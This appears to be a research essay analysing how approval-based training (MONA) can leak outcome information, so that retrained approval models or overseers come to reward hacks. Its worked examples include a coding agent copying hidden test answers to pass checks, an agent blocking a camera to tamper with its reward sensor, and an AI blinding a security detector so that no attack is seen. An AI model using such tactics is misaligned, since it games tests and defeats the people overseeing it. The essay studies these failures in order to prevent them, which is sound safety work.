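Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a short-sighted agent can find the first part of a long hack by accident if that part is also rewarded in the short term. They consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search, since strategies that look good but are secretly bad over a long period are hard to find by luck. Repeated updates weaken this reassurance because they preserve the hacks that are found by accident. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that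 resist antibiotics. Resistance spreads without any bacterium planning it, and hacks can spread without planning too when developers keep adjusting an approval function towards good scores.

The invented example also shows the effect of adding an incentive that spans rounds. In the first round, the hack gets 0.3 less approval than the honest action, so an agent that gets credit only for its current round has no reason to hack. But suppose that updates apply only to the actions an agent takes, and that training adds up approval over many rounds. Over nine rounds, always taking the honest action gets a total of 5.87, while always hacking gets 5.97, because each hack raises the approval of the next. If training counts nine or more rounds, the agent therefore gets more total approval by hacking from the start.

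This difference affects what overseers should look for. Under selection alone, no agent gives up approval now to get more later, and a hack gains approval only after it, or something similar, has produced a good recorded score. Overseers can therefore check which actions have gained approval because of their results. An agent with an incentive might also do things only to influence the update, such as doing the honest task badly on purpose so that the hack compares well.

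*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced a distinction between hidden and revealed incentives. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed to a learner that, given unlimited capacity and experience, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden from one that would not. In the invented example, an incentive to shape later approval is present from the first round. Whether training reveals it depends on which rewards count towards which actions.

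### The causal diagram across rounds

Extending the diagram behind Theorem 3.1 to several rounds means adding the outcomes $o_k$ of round $k$, the next approval function and the approval $r_{k+1}$ that the next agent earns:

$$a_k \;\to\; o_k \;\to\; A_{k+1} \;\to\; r_{k+1}$$

An action can now influence a later reward through the approval function. But if training in round $k$ adjusts $a_k$ using only the approval from $A_k$, then $r_{k+1}$ is not credited to $a_k$, and the agent has no control incentive on $A_{k+1}$. This holds whether the developers start each round with a new agent or continue training the old one, as long as they credit each action only with the approval from its own round.

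Adding up approval over rounds makes $r_{k+1}$ count, which creates the incentive. Keeping the agents that have done best over several rounds can have a similar effect. The agent would not necessarily try to increase its approval. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes agents that plan ahead but judge the future by their current reward function. Such an agent has reason to protect that function if it takes possible changes into account. In one example, the best strategy is to avoid the user and keep gathering rocks. An approval-trained agent with similar foresight might hide results that would lead its developers to revise approval.

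Relabelling is a less obvious way to create an incentive. RL programs often keep recent attempts in a replay buffer and train on them more than once. (In the coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the buffer held eight attempts.) This reuse doesn't matter here while approval stays the same. But suppose that attempts from round $k$ are still in the buffer after the update, and the program scores them again with the new approval function. The chain then becomes:

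$$a_k \;\to\; o_k \;\to\; A_{k+1} \;\to\; A_{k+1}(s_k, a_k)$$

The last quantity is now a reward for the old action. By the criterion behind Theorem 3.1, the agent has a control incentive on its outcomes and on the new approval function, although training still gives it no credit for any later action. Relabelling lets an action be rewarded for what happened after it, even though the developers may think of it as a way to correct outdated scores.

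This incentive is stronger when a single attempt can change the update more. If approval for an action is based on the average of 10,000 results between 0 and 1, one more result barely changes it. The effect is largest for rare actions, which are also the ones the overseer knows least about. In the invented example, a single trial raises the hack's approval from 0.3 to 0.44, and relabelling would give the higher figure to the attempt that caused the rise. The honest action's approval is still higher, so relabelling would not immediately favor the hack.

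When Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, he considered a related case in which the overseer may go back and rate any earlier action, and the agent learns to predict these ratings. He thought the agent would not try to manipulate the ratings, because it only takes the action with the highest predicted rating. But he added that the agent's predictions depend on how it predicts it will itself behave, because its current actions affect what the overseer does later.

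Suppose the overseer in the loan task rates each summary after learning whether the agent's decision was correct. An agent that expects to use a warm tone as a clue will predict that slanted summaries lead to correct decisions and therefore high ratings, while an agent that expects to ignore tone will see no advantage in slanting them. Either prediction can come true, because it is about what the agent itself will do next. Christiano's reassurance seems right if the agent predicts how the overseer would rate a given kind of summary regardless of what the agent does afterwards. It is weaker if the agent predicts the rating it will get after writing this summary and finishing the task, because the agent then considers the outcome when choosing what to write.

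Removing credit for later rewards is also harder in practice than in theory. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns half a point more on the current turn, but having cooperated on the previous turn adds a whole point. A learner that counts only the current reward should therefore defect every time. The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, with the credit for later rewards set to zero. In three of five runs, it still cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

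This happened because the agent usually repeated its previous choice. It therefore mostly cooperated just after it had cooperated, when the reward was 0, and mostly defected just after it had defected, when the reward was −1/2. As a result, the estimates credited the current choice with a benefit that came from the previous one. An agent kept from one round to the next could develop a similar error if hacking in one round tends to be followed by better approval for hacking in the next. Five runs of a toy game are little evidence of how often this would happen in a large system, but they show that setting the discount to zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

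### Where repeated retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of repeatedly retraining a model on data it has influenced. A prediction is performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. An approval model also influences its own training data, mainly by determining which actions the next agent takes.

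A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its own use gives back the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average error when each is measured on the data its own use produces. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin that leans further in the direction the model predicts. For one value of a feature, the chance of heads is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \mu + \varepsilon\theta$, where $\mu$ is the coin's own bias, $\theta$ the bias the model predicts, and $\varepsilon$ the strength of the model's influence. The stable model predicts $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, and the optimal one predicts $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

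With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the stable model gives heads a probability of 63.3 per cent, which is exactly right. The optimal model predicts 70 per cent, but the coin then comes up heads only 65 per cent of the time. The optimal model still has a slightly lower average squared error, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Selection and incentive differ in much the same way. Ordinary retraining takes each round's data as given, so it can reach the stable model without any pressure to change the coin. A procedure that also accounts for the model's effect on the data favours making the coin more lopsided.

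Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under certain conditions. The loss, which measures the model's error, must be smooth and strongly convex, roughly meaning that it is shaped like a bowl without flat stretches. The data must also respond only mildly to changes in the model. Specifically, $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ now stands for the largest change in the data per unit of change in the model, $\gamma$ for how strongly the loss curves, and $\beta$ for how quickly its slope can change. The data then shifts so little that each retraining changes the model less than the one before.

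An agent that always takes the most approved action does not satisfy this condition. When the hack's approval rises from just below the honest action's to just above it, the agent switches entirely to the hack, and the log then records only hacks. The loop can then have more than one stable point, and the invented example has two if updates apply only to actions the agent takes. At one, the honest action has an approval of 0.7 and the untried hack 0.3. The approval model predicts everything in the log correctly, so retraining changes nothing. At the other, the agent always hacks, and the model correctly predicts a return of 1.0. The loop could stay at the honest point indefinitely, but a few trials of the hack could move it to the other.

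There may also be no stable point. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates between predictions of 1 and 0 forever. Approval could alternate in a similar way for an action that works only when it is rare, such as asking a busy engineer for help. Once overseers approve it, every agent does it and the engineer stops answering. Approval then falls, the requests stop, and the action starts working again.

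More recent theory covers cases where the model's influence is strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the average outcome has a part that doesn't depend on the model, which he calls a stable signal, and a part proportional to the model's own prediction. With squared error and a penalty on large predictions, one round of retraining gives

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + b f_t}{1+\delta}$$

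where $f_t$ is the model in round $t$, $f^*$ is the stable signal with strength $\alpha$, $b$ is the strength of the model's influence and $\delta$ is the size of the penalty. If $|b| < 1 + \delta$, retraining converges to a multiple of $f^*$, and the distance to that limit shrinks by a factor of $|b|/(1+\delta)$ each round. Even a very strong influence does not prevent this if the penalty is large enough.

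Hardt gives the example of a video platform that predicts how long people will watch. Prominent placement increases watch time, but the stable signal might be the quality of the video, in which case retraining brings the ranking closer to quality. In the approval loop, retraining would instead settle on ranking the hack first. The stable signal there is the part of the measured outcome that does not depend on approval, and the hack's return of 1.0 is as independent of approval as the honest action's 0.7. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cautions against treating performative prediction as merely a new name for Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The invented hack exploits a bad measure and needs no performative effect, but a real approval loop could have both problems.

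A performative effect can also distort approval when the model influences some outcomes more than others. Hardt shows that without the penalty, the stable prediction for each input is its stable signal divided by $1 - b$, where $b$ may now differ between inputs. Suppose two coding styles each have a stable signal of 0.4. If approval doesn't affect the first style's score, $b = 0$ and its stable approval is 0.4. If an automatic reviewer trained on the same approval data gives higher scores to whatever is already approved, so that $b = 0.5$ for the second style, that style's stable approval is 0.8, although the two are otherwise equally good.

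Hardt's result assumes that using a model may change how often each kind of input appears but never removes any kind. For approval, this means that agents must keep trying every kind of action. An agent that only does what its overseer approves will not meet this assumption, which is why the invented loop can stay at its honest point. Exploration makes Hardt's result more applicable, along with his finding that the first model's influence shrinks geometrically as long as $|b|$ stays below $1+\delta$ by some fixed margin. This holds even if the environment keeps changing and retraining never settles. In the approval loop, the first model is the judgement the overseer formed before seeing any results.

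## Approval models retrained on observed results

An approval model learns to judge steps from labelled examples. People can supply the labels, but their time is expensive, and a cheaper source exists wherever a program can check the final result. A developer takes an unfinished attempt, has an AI model complete it many times from a given step, and labels the step with the share of completions that succeed:

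$$\hat{q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c(\tau_j)$$

Here $\tau_j$ is the $j$-th of $N$ completions after the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $c$ is 1 if the checker accepts the completion and 0 if it doesn't. After training on many such labels, a reward model can score a new step before the task ends.

Suppose a coding agent copies the file of hidden tests into its working folder, and a model then completes the program eight times. Six of the eight programs pass, so copying the file gets a label of 0.75. But four of those six just print the expected answers from the copied file, and only two of the eight, or 0.25, solve the problem. If the agent had sketched an algorithm instead, five of eight programs might have passed, all by solving the problem, for a label of 0.625. Copying the file gets the higher label, so a myopic agent trained on these labels learns to copy the file.

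More completions would not correct the label. Increasing the number from eight to 8,000 reduces the label's standard error from about 0.15 to about 0.005, but the label still settles near 0.75 because the checker accepts the printed answers every time.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) is a system for scoring the steps of mathematical reasoning that uses automatic labels instead of human annotation. As the reward in step-by-step RL, its scores raised the accuracy of the language model Mistral-7B from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent on the harder MATH set. When the scores were also used to choose among several finished answers, accuracy rose further, to 89.1 and 43.5 per cent. Both sets are easy for current models. On MATH, choosing among answers added more than twice as much as training did. Choosing doesn't change the model, so a hack that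 the scores fail to catch affects the next round only if someone trains on the chosen answers.

Mathematics problems with known answers also give an agent little to exploit. The answer is fixed before the model starts, so the worst that can happen is that the model reaches it through luck or bad reasoning. An agent that can edit files or choose what to measure has more ways to satisfy a checker.

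Heath suggests automated science as one setting for further study, since an agent could select data and reformulate hypotheses until a result is statistically significant. Step labels would encourage this. Suppose a drug has no effect, and the checker accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time. A study that measures one outcome then succeeds in 5 per cent of completions, while a study that measures 20 independent outcomes and reports only the most striking one succeeds in 64 per cent. The decision to measure 20 outcomes therefore gets a label of 0.64 instead of 0.05, even though measuring more outcomes is legitimate and the harm comes from the later decision about what to report.

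### Why MONA excludes these labels

The training algorithm treats an outcome-derived label just like approval, since both are numbers attached to a single step. Farquhar and colleagues nonetheless exclude several existing methods of generating step-level feedback automatically, including *Math-Shepherd*, because the labels depend on observed consequences.

A training method needs more than step-by-step feedback to be safe in the way MONA intends. In the comments under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, a reader asked whether MONA just meant giving feedback on the process and not on outcomes. A reply added a second, partly independent requirement, that training must not credit earlier steps with later rewards. In the coding experiment, ordinary RL met only the first requirement when it trained the test-writing step. Myopic training on outcome-derived labels meets only the second, because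 it passes no credit back to earlier steps but the labels already reflect later results.

The rule is harder to apply to a trained model than to a single label. Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to come from a model built in much the same way as an ordinary reward model. Such a model scores a new step without observing that step's consequences, even if it was trained on completions of earlier attempts. A narrow reading of the rule would permit this. The blog post bans step rewards worked backwards from outcomes, which suggests a stricter reading. The example of the copied test file supports the stricter reading, because the agent earns high approval for copying the file even though nobody completes that attempt. The approval model has learned that such attempts tend to pass.

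### Whose completions set the label

A label measures a step's value to whichever model finishes the task. In the example, half of the completions used the copied answers and always passed, while the other half tried to solve the problem and passed half the time. If $h$ is the share that uses the copied answers, the label is

$$\hat{q} = h + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-h)$$

and the honest share is the second term alone. The other step, sketching an algorithm, keeps its label of 0.625 throughout.

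| Completions that use the copied answers | Label for copying the file | Honest share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 25% | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 90% | 0.950 | 0.050 |

If the completing model uses the copied answers less than a quarter of the time, sketching the algorithm gets the higher label, so training favours it. Above a quarter, training favours copying the file. This ranking can flip without any change to the labelling procedure if developers refresh their labels each round with completions by the latest agent. That agent may already print copied answers whenever it finds them, which can raise $h$ above a quarter. This is the update loop between rounds again, with the labels as its measured returns.

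Keeping one frozen model for all completions prevents this drift, but the agent can still influence that model, as the tone of the loan summaries did. For example, a coding agent might leave a comment giving the location of the expected answers, which makes even a fairly honest model more likely to use them.

Caleb Biddulph, a co-author of the MONA paper, had earlier proposed a similar arrangement called "incremental steering". A stronger model takes the next step in a chain of reasoning, a weaker one continues from there, and the stronger model's reward depends on the final result. Biddulph thought this might tie training more closely to real outcomes than asking the weaker model for an evaluation. He also expected it to need more data, and warned that the stronger model might manipulate the weaker one into completing a multi-step hack.

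Knight Lee, who was discussing the blog post with him, liked the idea because the stronger model's reasoning would have to make sense to another model. But Lee doubted that it would reduce hacking as MONA does. The weaker model would have to reject bad subgoals very reliably, or the stronger one would spend part of its reasoning steering towards them. In the table's terms, $h$ has to be low both on ordinary attempts and on attempts that an optimized agent has prepared.

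### A pilot in the camera gridworld

Heath's approval models learned from the results of past attempts in Camera Dropbox, a four-by-four gridworld with two boxes, one blocking box and a limit of 50 moves. The agent can block the camera to score twice, which also switches off a monitoring penalty. Farquhar and colleagues use this hack as a simple model of an agent that tampers with the sensors its reward depends on. The gridworld also let them study longer sequences of actions than they could with language models.

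In place of the near-ideal approval from the original runs, Heath trained two simple classifiers on steps sampled from recorded attempts. From the time, the state of the board and the action, one classifier predicts the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking. Approval is the difference:

$$r^A(t,s,a) = P(\text{intended} \mid t,s,a) - P(\text{hack} \mid t,s,a)$$

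Some versions also calibrate the classifiers, adjusting their outputs so that events given a 30 per cent probability happen about 30 per cent of the time. The best run used calibration, 512 sampled steps and fully myopic training. The table compares this run with the released results from the original experiments. The last figure in the "neither" row is calculated by subtraction.

| | Ordinary RL | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best learned approval |
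|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Behaved as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Did neither | 0.7% | 0.1% | 88.1% |
| Training steps | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

The zero in the last column is weak evidence of safety. If each attempt uses all 50 moves, 1,536 steps are about 31 attempts, compared with 20,000 in a run of a million steps. Even the longest pilot runs had 3,072 steps, or about 61 full attempts. An agent that has practised so little may not be able to carry out the hack. Heath makes this point too, and adds that most settings had only one run, so some of the differences could be due to luck.

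A fairer comparison would train an agent with ordinary RL for the same 1,536 steps, using the same software. If that agent did not hack either, the zero under learned approval would not show that learned approval prevents hacking. Heath's software can run ordinary RL, but the 91.5 per cent figure comes from the much longer original runs.

It is also unclear why the agent so rarely behaved as intended. Heath suggests that the classifiers may be noisy enough to suppress both good and bad behaviour. Noise alone may not explain this, because Farquhar and colleagues found that MONA can work well even when the overseer's foresight is noisy. A run of a million steps with the same classifiers would help show whether the cause was a poor approval signal or too little training. Heath notes that after such a run the agent could behave competently or start hacking again.

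The more serious limitation is that one of the classifiers learns from examples of hacking that someone has identified. Its prediction counts against approval. Suppose that when the agent blocks the camera, the attempt ends in the hack 80 per cent of the time and in the intended behaviour 10 per cent of the time. Accurate classifiers would give blocking an approval of 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. A model trained to predict the measured score would rate blocking highly, because the hack scores twice instead of once.

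The pilot's approval therefore depends on outcomes that someone has already sorted into good and bad, but MONA is meant for cases where nobody can do that sorting. Heath leaves to future work the constructions closest to completion-based labels, in which the overseer or a simulated agent finishes the task. A direct test of outcome leakage would be to train the classifiers on the measured score alone, retrain them on each new agent's attempts, and count hacks after every round.

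The gridworld would also allow a test of partial myopia. Heath let the agent add up approval over four steps instead of one, and no strong hacking appeared there either, though training was again short. In their longer experiments, Farquhar and colleagues found that looking further ahead trades some safety for performance, and that the tradeoff is hard to predict once the horizon exceeds one step. If the approval model were also trained on results, the agent would have two sources of foresight, the longer horizon and the approval model, and a hack that returned could have come from either.

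### Errors that retraining repairs

Leaving an approval model unchanged is also risky, because an agent that trains against it for long enough will find its mistakes. Heath cites work by Gao and colleagues on optimizing against a learned reward model. As the optimization got stronger, performance on a more trustworthy "gold-standard" reward first improved and then got worse, because the agent had started to exploit actions that the learned model overrated.

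Retraining can fix some of these mistakes. In a separate discussion, Biddulph considered whether training language models to reason at length might make new kinds of reward hacking possible. He thought developers could reduce the problem at least somewhat by continuing to train the reward model while the agent trains, and by letting the reward model reason at length too.

How much this helps depends on what the new labels measure. Let $A$ be the approval an action receives, $M$ its measured return and $U$ its real usefulness. The error in approval then has two parts:

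$$A - U = (A - M) + (M - U)$$

Retraining an approval model on observed results reduces the mismatch between approval and the measured results. If approval is too high for actions that later score badly, the log will contain those low scores, and the next approval model will rate such actions lower. Retraining does not correct errors in the measurement itself, and as the mismatch shrinks, approval reflects the faulty measurement more closely.

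The two effects can follow one another. In the earlier invented example, the honest action had a starting approval of 0.6 and a measured return of 0.7, while the hack had a starting approval of 0.3 and a measured return of 1.0. We can add a third action, a polished but mostly wrong piece of work, with a starting approval of 0.8 and a measured return of 0.2. The agent takes the action with the highest approval, and each update replaces approval with the measured return. In the second round, the agent also happens to try the hack once.

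| Round | Action the agent prefers | Measured return | Real usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polished but wrong | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Honest | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | Hack | 1.0 | 0.0 |

In the first update, the observed results correct a real mistake by the overseer, who had been fooled by presentation. The second update does equally well on measured return but makes the agent useless. A developer who looked only at that column would see steady progress from 0.2 to 1.0, and after the first round would have good reason to believe that retraining works. To tell the two updates apart, the developer needs a check on usefulness other than the score used to train the approval model.

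Developers can also retrain an approval model without using results. A comment under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues sketches how this could work for a model that solves a problem through a long chain of reasoning:

1. A human rater receives the problem, an intended solution, the reasoning so far and two possible next steps, and chooses the better step.
2. Two AI debaters argue over the steps, for instance by pointing out that one of them merely rephrases a sentence from much earlier, until the rater is convinced.
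3. A judge model learns to imitate the rater, and the debaters learn to convince the judge.
4. The approval model learns from a score derived from the judge. All of this continues, with a human still involved, as the agent improves.

Raters would also be instructed to score any leap they couldn't follow, even a correct one, below several smaller steps that reached the same conclusion. This gives up some performance so that people can check the agent's reasoning.

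New judgements from raters let the approval model keep up with changes in the agent's behaviour. If the agent starts producing steps that look impressive but achieve nothing, raters can mark them down, and the next approval model will too. But this corrects only mistakes that raters can recognize before seeing the results, whereas a log of results might also reveal mistakes that every rater missed. Raters judge better when they can see the intended solution, but many real tasks don't have one.

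The comment acknowledges that a long enough chain of reasoning, or a capable enough agent, might confuse raters so much that their feedback no longer relates to success in the world. It argues that an agent could win undeserved approval even more easily if raters judged only the end result of a task that takes weeks. That is a reasonable defence when the alternative is ordinary RL with human ratings at the end, but it doesn't settle whether confused raters should start to learn from results.

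### Should the evaluator learn what works?

Lee proposed a generalization of MONA in which the evaluator can learn from results. A weaker, relatively trusted model makes the decisions, and a stronger, untrusted model advises it. Training rewards the adviser when the weaker model approves of its advice, whether or not the advice succeeds, but the weaker model may learn over time which ideas work better. MONA corresponds to the case where the weaker model learns nothing from results.

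A commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues argued that if developers train the weaker model to solve the task, it will learn to accept whatever the stronger model advises and will stop being a constraint. The commenter called this problem "pretty fatal to the proposal". Without that training, the commenter argued, the system probably loses the main benefit of RL, which is to produce actions that are hard to think of but easy to evaluate. The commenter described this second objection as only a rule of thumb.

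Lee did not see how the first problem would arise. If the weaker model accepted everything, all advice would earn the maximum reward, so the reward would not favour good advice and the adviser would drift towards impressive-sounding nonsense. He thought the weaker model can reward only ideas it understands, meaning ideas it can predict will succeed. The final reward would reach the adviser only through these predictions, mixed with the weaker model's own values.

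Biddulph replied that he thought Lee's scheme was essentially MONA if the weaker model was not updated, because the stronger model would learn to answer the weaker model's questions in advance and anticipate its preferences. If the weaker model was updated, he expected the stronger model to end up suggesting exactly the actions that maximize reward, and the weaker model to carry them out. He noted that nothing in the training directly determines how the weaker model scores advice, and assumed it would give high scores to suggestions it decided to follow. He thought a small amount of training would produce something in between, motivated partly by long-term reward and partly by the weaker model's original values, with no guarantee about the mixture.

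Lee accepted this for an extremely capable weaker model that cares only about reward, but he still expected light training to keep much of the safety. A less optimized evaluator would remain more human-like, so it would tend to accept ideas that people could recognize as brilliant once they saw them. A more heavily optimized evaluator would also accept ideas that work for no reason anyone can see.

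Biddulph agreed that light training was safer than heavy training, "but not a lot safer", and wanted a more theoretical reason to trust it. He added that if other techniques could keep the evaluator human-like despite its training, developers could perhaps apply them directly to the agent. Lee answered that this might reduce capability too much, but that applying them only to the evaluator would still let the adviser come up with clever ideas.

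Lee's point about nonsense is a good objection to the claim that the weaker model will accept everything. Training on results pushes the model to stay selective, since it gets less reward when it follows bad advice. But it can learn which ideas succeed without learning why. After enough attempts that passed by copying the test file, it can predict that the next one will pass too. That counts as understanding the idea by Lee's definition, though the model may not detect that the programs only print the answers. Its original values might still lead it to refuse, and the disagreement is about how long those values would survive training that rewards it for accepting.

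Whether training counts as light also depends on the evaluator's initial judgments and the number of rounds, not just the size of each update. An evaluator that strongly disapproves of a hack takes more training on results before it approves of the hack than one that is nearly indifferent. Small updates also accumulate over repeated rounds, as in the earlier example, unless each round starts again from the original evaluator, which would discard what it had learned in earlier rounds.

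The original experiments offer some evidence that the evaluator need not learn from results at all. Another reader of the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues asked whether the overseer might as well choose the actions itself. A reply pointed out that the agent's ground-truth reward rose during MONA training in both language-model tasks. The agent's starting score shows what the untrained model could do, so if the overseer and the agent began as the same model, the agent came to outperform its overseer. This counts against the second half of the dilemma, that leaving the evaluator untrained gives up the benefit of RL.

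The evidence has limits, which the reply partly acknowledges. The agents also received feedback that did not come from an AI overseer, such as whether the program passed its tests and whether the loan decision was correct. In the coding task, the overseer also had an advantage because only the agent was instructed to program badly. The improvement therefore does not show how much an agent could improve from an overseer's untrained judgement alone.

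Lee expected the answer to vary with the task. He thought MONA might perform as well as the best RL-trained models on tasks where good ideas are obvious once someone proposes them. He thought neither his scheme nor MONA would help where ideas are harder to evaluate than to produce, because the evaluator would in effect be working alone. He saw a use for a trained evaluator in intermediate cases, where judging an idea is hard but easier than coming up with it, and where an agent trained on an untrained evaluator's approval might learn mainly to flatter.

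Lee's and Biddulph's positions are closer than their predictions suggest. Lee described his scheme as a possible backup in case MONA falls short in capabilities, and Biddulph hoped that MONA would work without training the evaluator but was willing to try a little such training if it didn't. Results would then start to influence approval just when the overseer's own judgement has proved too weak for the task, and such an overseer is also less able to notice when a good result comes from a hack.

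## Human overseers who learn from consequences

A person who approves an agent's actions can learn from results without anyone retraining a model. They see what a click does, remember which methods worked last month, and follow guidance from colleagues who have watched hundreds of attempts. This can change what they approve next. Developers can list the data that went into an approval model and, if necessary, train a new one without it, but they can't list everything an experienced person has learned from or remove its influence.

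### What the overseer sees during a task

In a discussion about booking a restaurant table, Shah suggested that the overseer of a computer-using agent should see the literal next state. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu" when the agent should have clicked "Book". Seeing the new page before rating the click would prevent many of these errors. Shah did not expect such an error to do much harm, because the overseer can see the history of the attempt. They would approve going back and clicking the right link, and would be unlikely to repeat the mistake immediately. The agent might take some unnecessary clicks but would still book the table.

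The suggestion is compatible with Theorem 3.1, because approval that depends on the next state gives the agent another reason to control that state but still no reason to control later ones.

How much outcome information the overseer gets this way depends on what happens before the next state appears. If the agent clicks a link, the overseer sees a page, but if it clicks a button that runs the tests, the overseer sees the pass rate. Shah also advised developers to group tiny actions into larger steps of perhaps 100 clicks. The next state may then show a finished booking or a complete test run, and a busy overseer can rate the whole step by its result without checking how the agent got there. In the sorting problem, a step of this size could include writing ten copies of one test, writing the useless program and running it, and the overseer would then see a perfect score.

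Another reader suggested letting the overseer look at the result of an action and undo mistakes where the software allows it. This would help with wrong links. But it would also let an overseer try several actions, undo each one, and approve whichever led to the best-looking screen, which is a small search over outcomes.

Overseers also see the results of earlier steps when they judge later ones. Without this information, they couldn't know that the agent is on the wrong page and should go back. But it can also teach them which methods work. Suppose an agent's second step is to ask a help desk to skip an identity check. The overseer has doubts but approves, and the help desk agrees. When the agent makes a similar request to another office in its sixth step, the overseer may approve it more readily. Training gives the second step no credit for this, but the sixth step gets more approval because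 the second one worked, so outcome leakage has occurred within a single attempt.

### What the overseer carries into the next task

Overseers' memories of past outcomes also influence their approvals over longer periods, even without a formal record of results. A customer's complaint or a colleague's remark over lunch may be enough. A frozen approval model will give the same action the same rating next year, but the person who supplied its training labels may have changed their mind by then.

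Written guidance can pass information about outcomes to raters who never saw them. Suppose the raters of an office agent notice that it completes tasks more often when it edits a database directly than when it fills in a request form. Someone adds a line to the rating handbook: "Prefer direct database access where available." A new rater follows the rule without knowing that it came from completion rates, or that the form exists to catch mistakes. Replacing all the raters between rounds would not remove this information, because it would still be in the handbook.

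Organizations have a similar problem with human staff. The Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Trust the process not the product* (2019) advises reviewers to consider what was known at the time of a decision before they give feedback. If staff decide by general rules, reviewers should ask them about different scenarios, to check that they aren't applying a rule only because it once worked in another situation. For the handbook, a reviewer might ask whether the rule about databases would still make sense for a payment that needs a second signature.

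This is a form of process accountability, in which people answer for how they reached a decision, rather than outcome accountability, in which they answer for how it turned out. The distinction applies to overseers as well as agents. An overseer whose manager counts how many approved actions succeeded has a reason to find out what succeeds and approve more of it, even if the training plan is to ignore results. The Colorado advice is sensible, but it is based on research into biased judgement, not on a test of whether the recommended questions work.

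### Approving what has worked before

Overseers might try to avoid the problem by not looking at the results of the action they are judging. In an online discussion of how to reward advanced agents, Christiano and the computer engineer Wei Dai examined why this may not be enough.

The discussion started with an action that reliably turns out well for reasons that are hard to discover. Dai asked why the overseer couldn't simply observe that it works and approve it. He guessed that the overseer was at a disadvantage because the agent had learned from all its training, while the overseer judged each action afresh. Giving the overseer access to the past data might help.

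Christiano saw two difficulties with overseers learning from consequences. If they approve an action on the grounds that "well it worked, didn't it?", the agent may again know something they don't, such as why the action only looked good. Overseers with access to the data may also be unable to learn as much from it as the agent did. Training adjusts the agent's parameters until it acts well, which can give it an understanding that no explicit study of the same data would produce.

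Dai wanted a story in which this leads to trouble, and Christiano gave him one about security. Someone wants an AI to protect them from attack, so they reward it when they see no sign of one. The AI searches for actions that will lead them to conclude that no attack happened. It finds that it can disable whatever would have detected an attack, and leaves them unprotected.

This puzzled Dai, because he had understood that an approval-directed overseer rewards an action only if they can foresee its good consequences themselves. The overseer in the story looks at results. Christiano's reply can be set out as an argument:

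1. Overseers sometimes expect an action to go well because similar actions have gone well before.
2. This kind of reasoning is too important to leave out. If a model trained on past data can predict good consequences that the overseer can't, an agent trained on the overseer's approval has no reason to use that knowledge, and it will be less capable than its competitors.
3. An overseer who does reason this way can approve an action that only appeared to work in the past.
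4. The danger in the security story can therefore arise even if nobody looks at an action's own results before approving it.

The third premise needs some support, since a long record of success ought to count as some evidence. An invented example shows when such a record misleads. Before trying a new security measure, an overseer thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of protecting the network, a 69 per cent chance of doing nothing and a 1 per cent chance of blinding the detector. A week passes without an alarm 90 per cent of the time if the measure protects the network, 50 per cent of the time if it does nothing and always if it blinds the detector. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the following results.

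| Quiet weeks in a row | Protects the network | Does nothing | Blinds the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 0.6% | 8.7% |
| 30 | 56.0% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| 40 | 30.7% | 0.0% | 69.3% |

Ten quiet weeks are good evidence that the measure does something. After that, more quiet weeks are suspicious, because even a measure that really protects should have let an alarm through by now. But this only helps an overseer who thought of the third possibility. An overseer who didn't would be over 99 per cent confident in the measure after ten weeks and would grow more confident every week. When the agent proposes something similar, that overseer will approve it without having seen any of its consequences.

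### Do people run the same risk on their own?

Dai objected to treating this as a special problem of overseeing an AI. An overseer who asks how much they would approve of an action if they had thought of it themselves would sometimes approve one with bad consequences they hadn't foreseen. But the same would happen if they made all the decisions alone.

Christiano disagreed, saying that people who make sophisticated decisions understand why those decisions work. He allowed two exceptions. People might find a great action by chance, in which case they can also be unlucky, or they might run a very powerful search, which is dangerous for the same reason a powerful agent is.

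After Christiano granted that overseers must sometimes rely on past success, Dai raised the objection again, using a version of the security example without AI. A person with an imperfect detector tries various ways to protect a network. One of them happens to fool the detector, so the person uses it much more. The person doesn't understand why the method seems to work, which is hard to reconcile with Christiano's claim about people who decide for themselves.

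Dai is right that past success can mislead anyone, but Christiano's exception for powerful search suggests that the risk is greater when an agent makes the proposals. Suppose one protective measure in 1,000 blinds the detector. A person who tries ten measures has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one. A search through 10,000 will almost certainly find some, and if it ranks measures by how few alarms follow, it will put those at the top.

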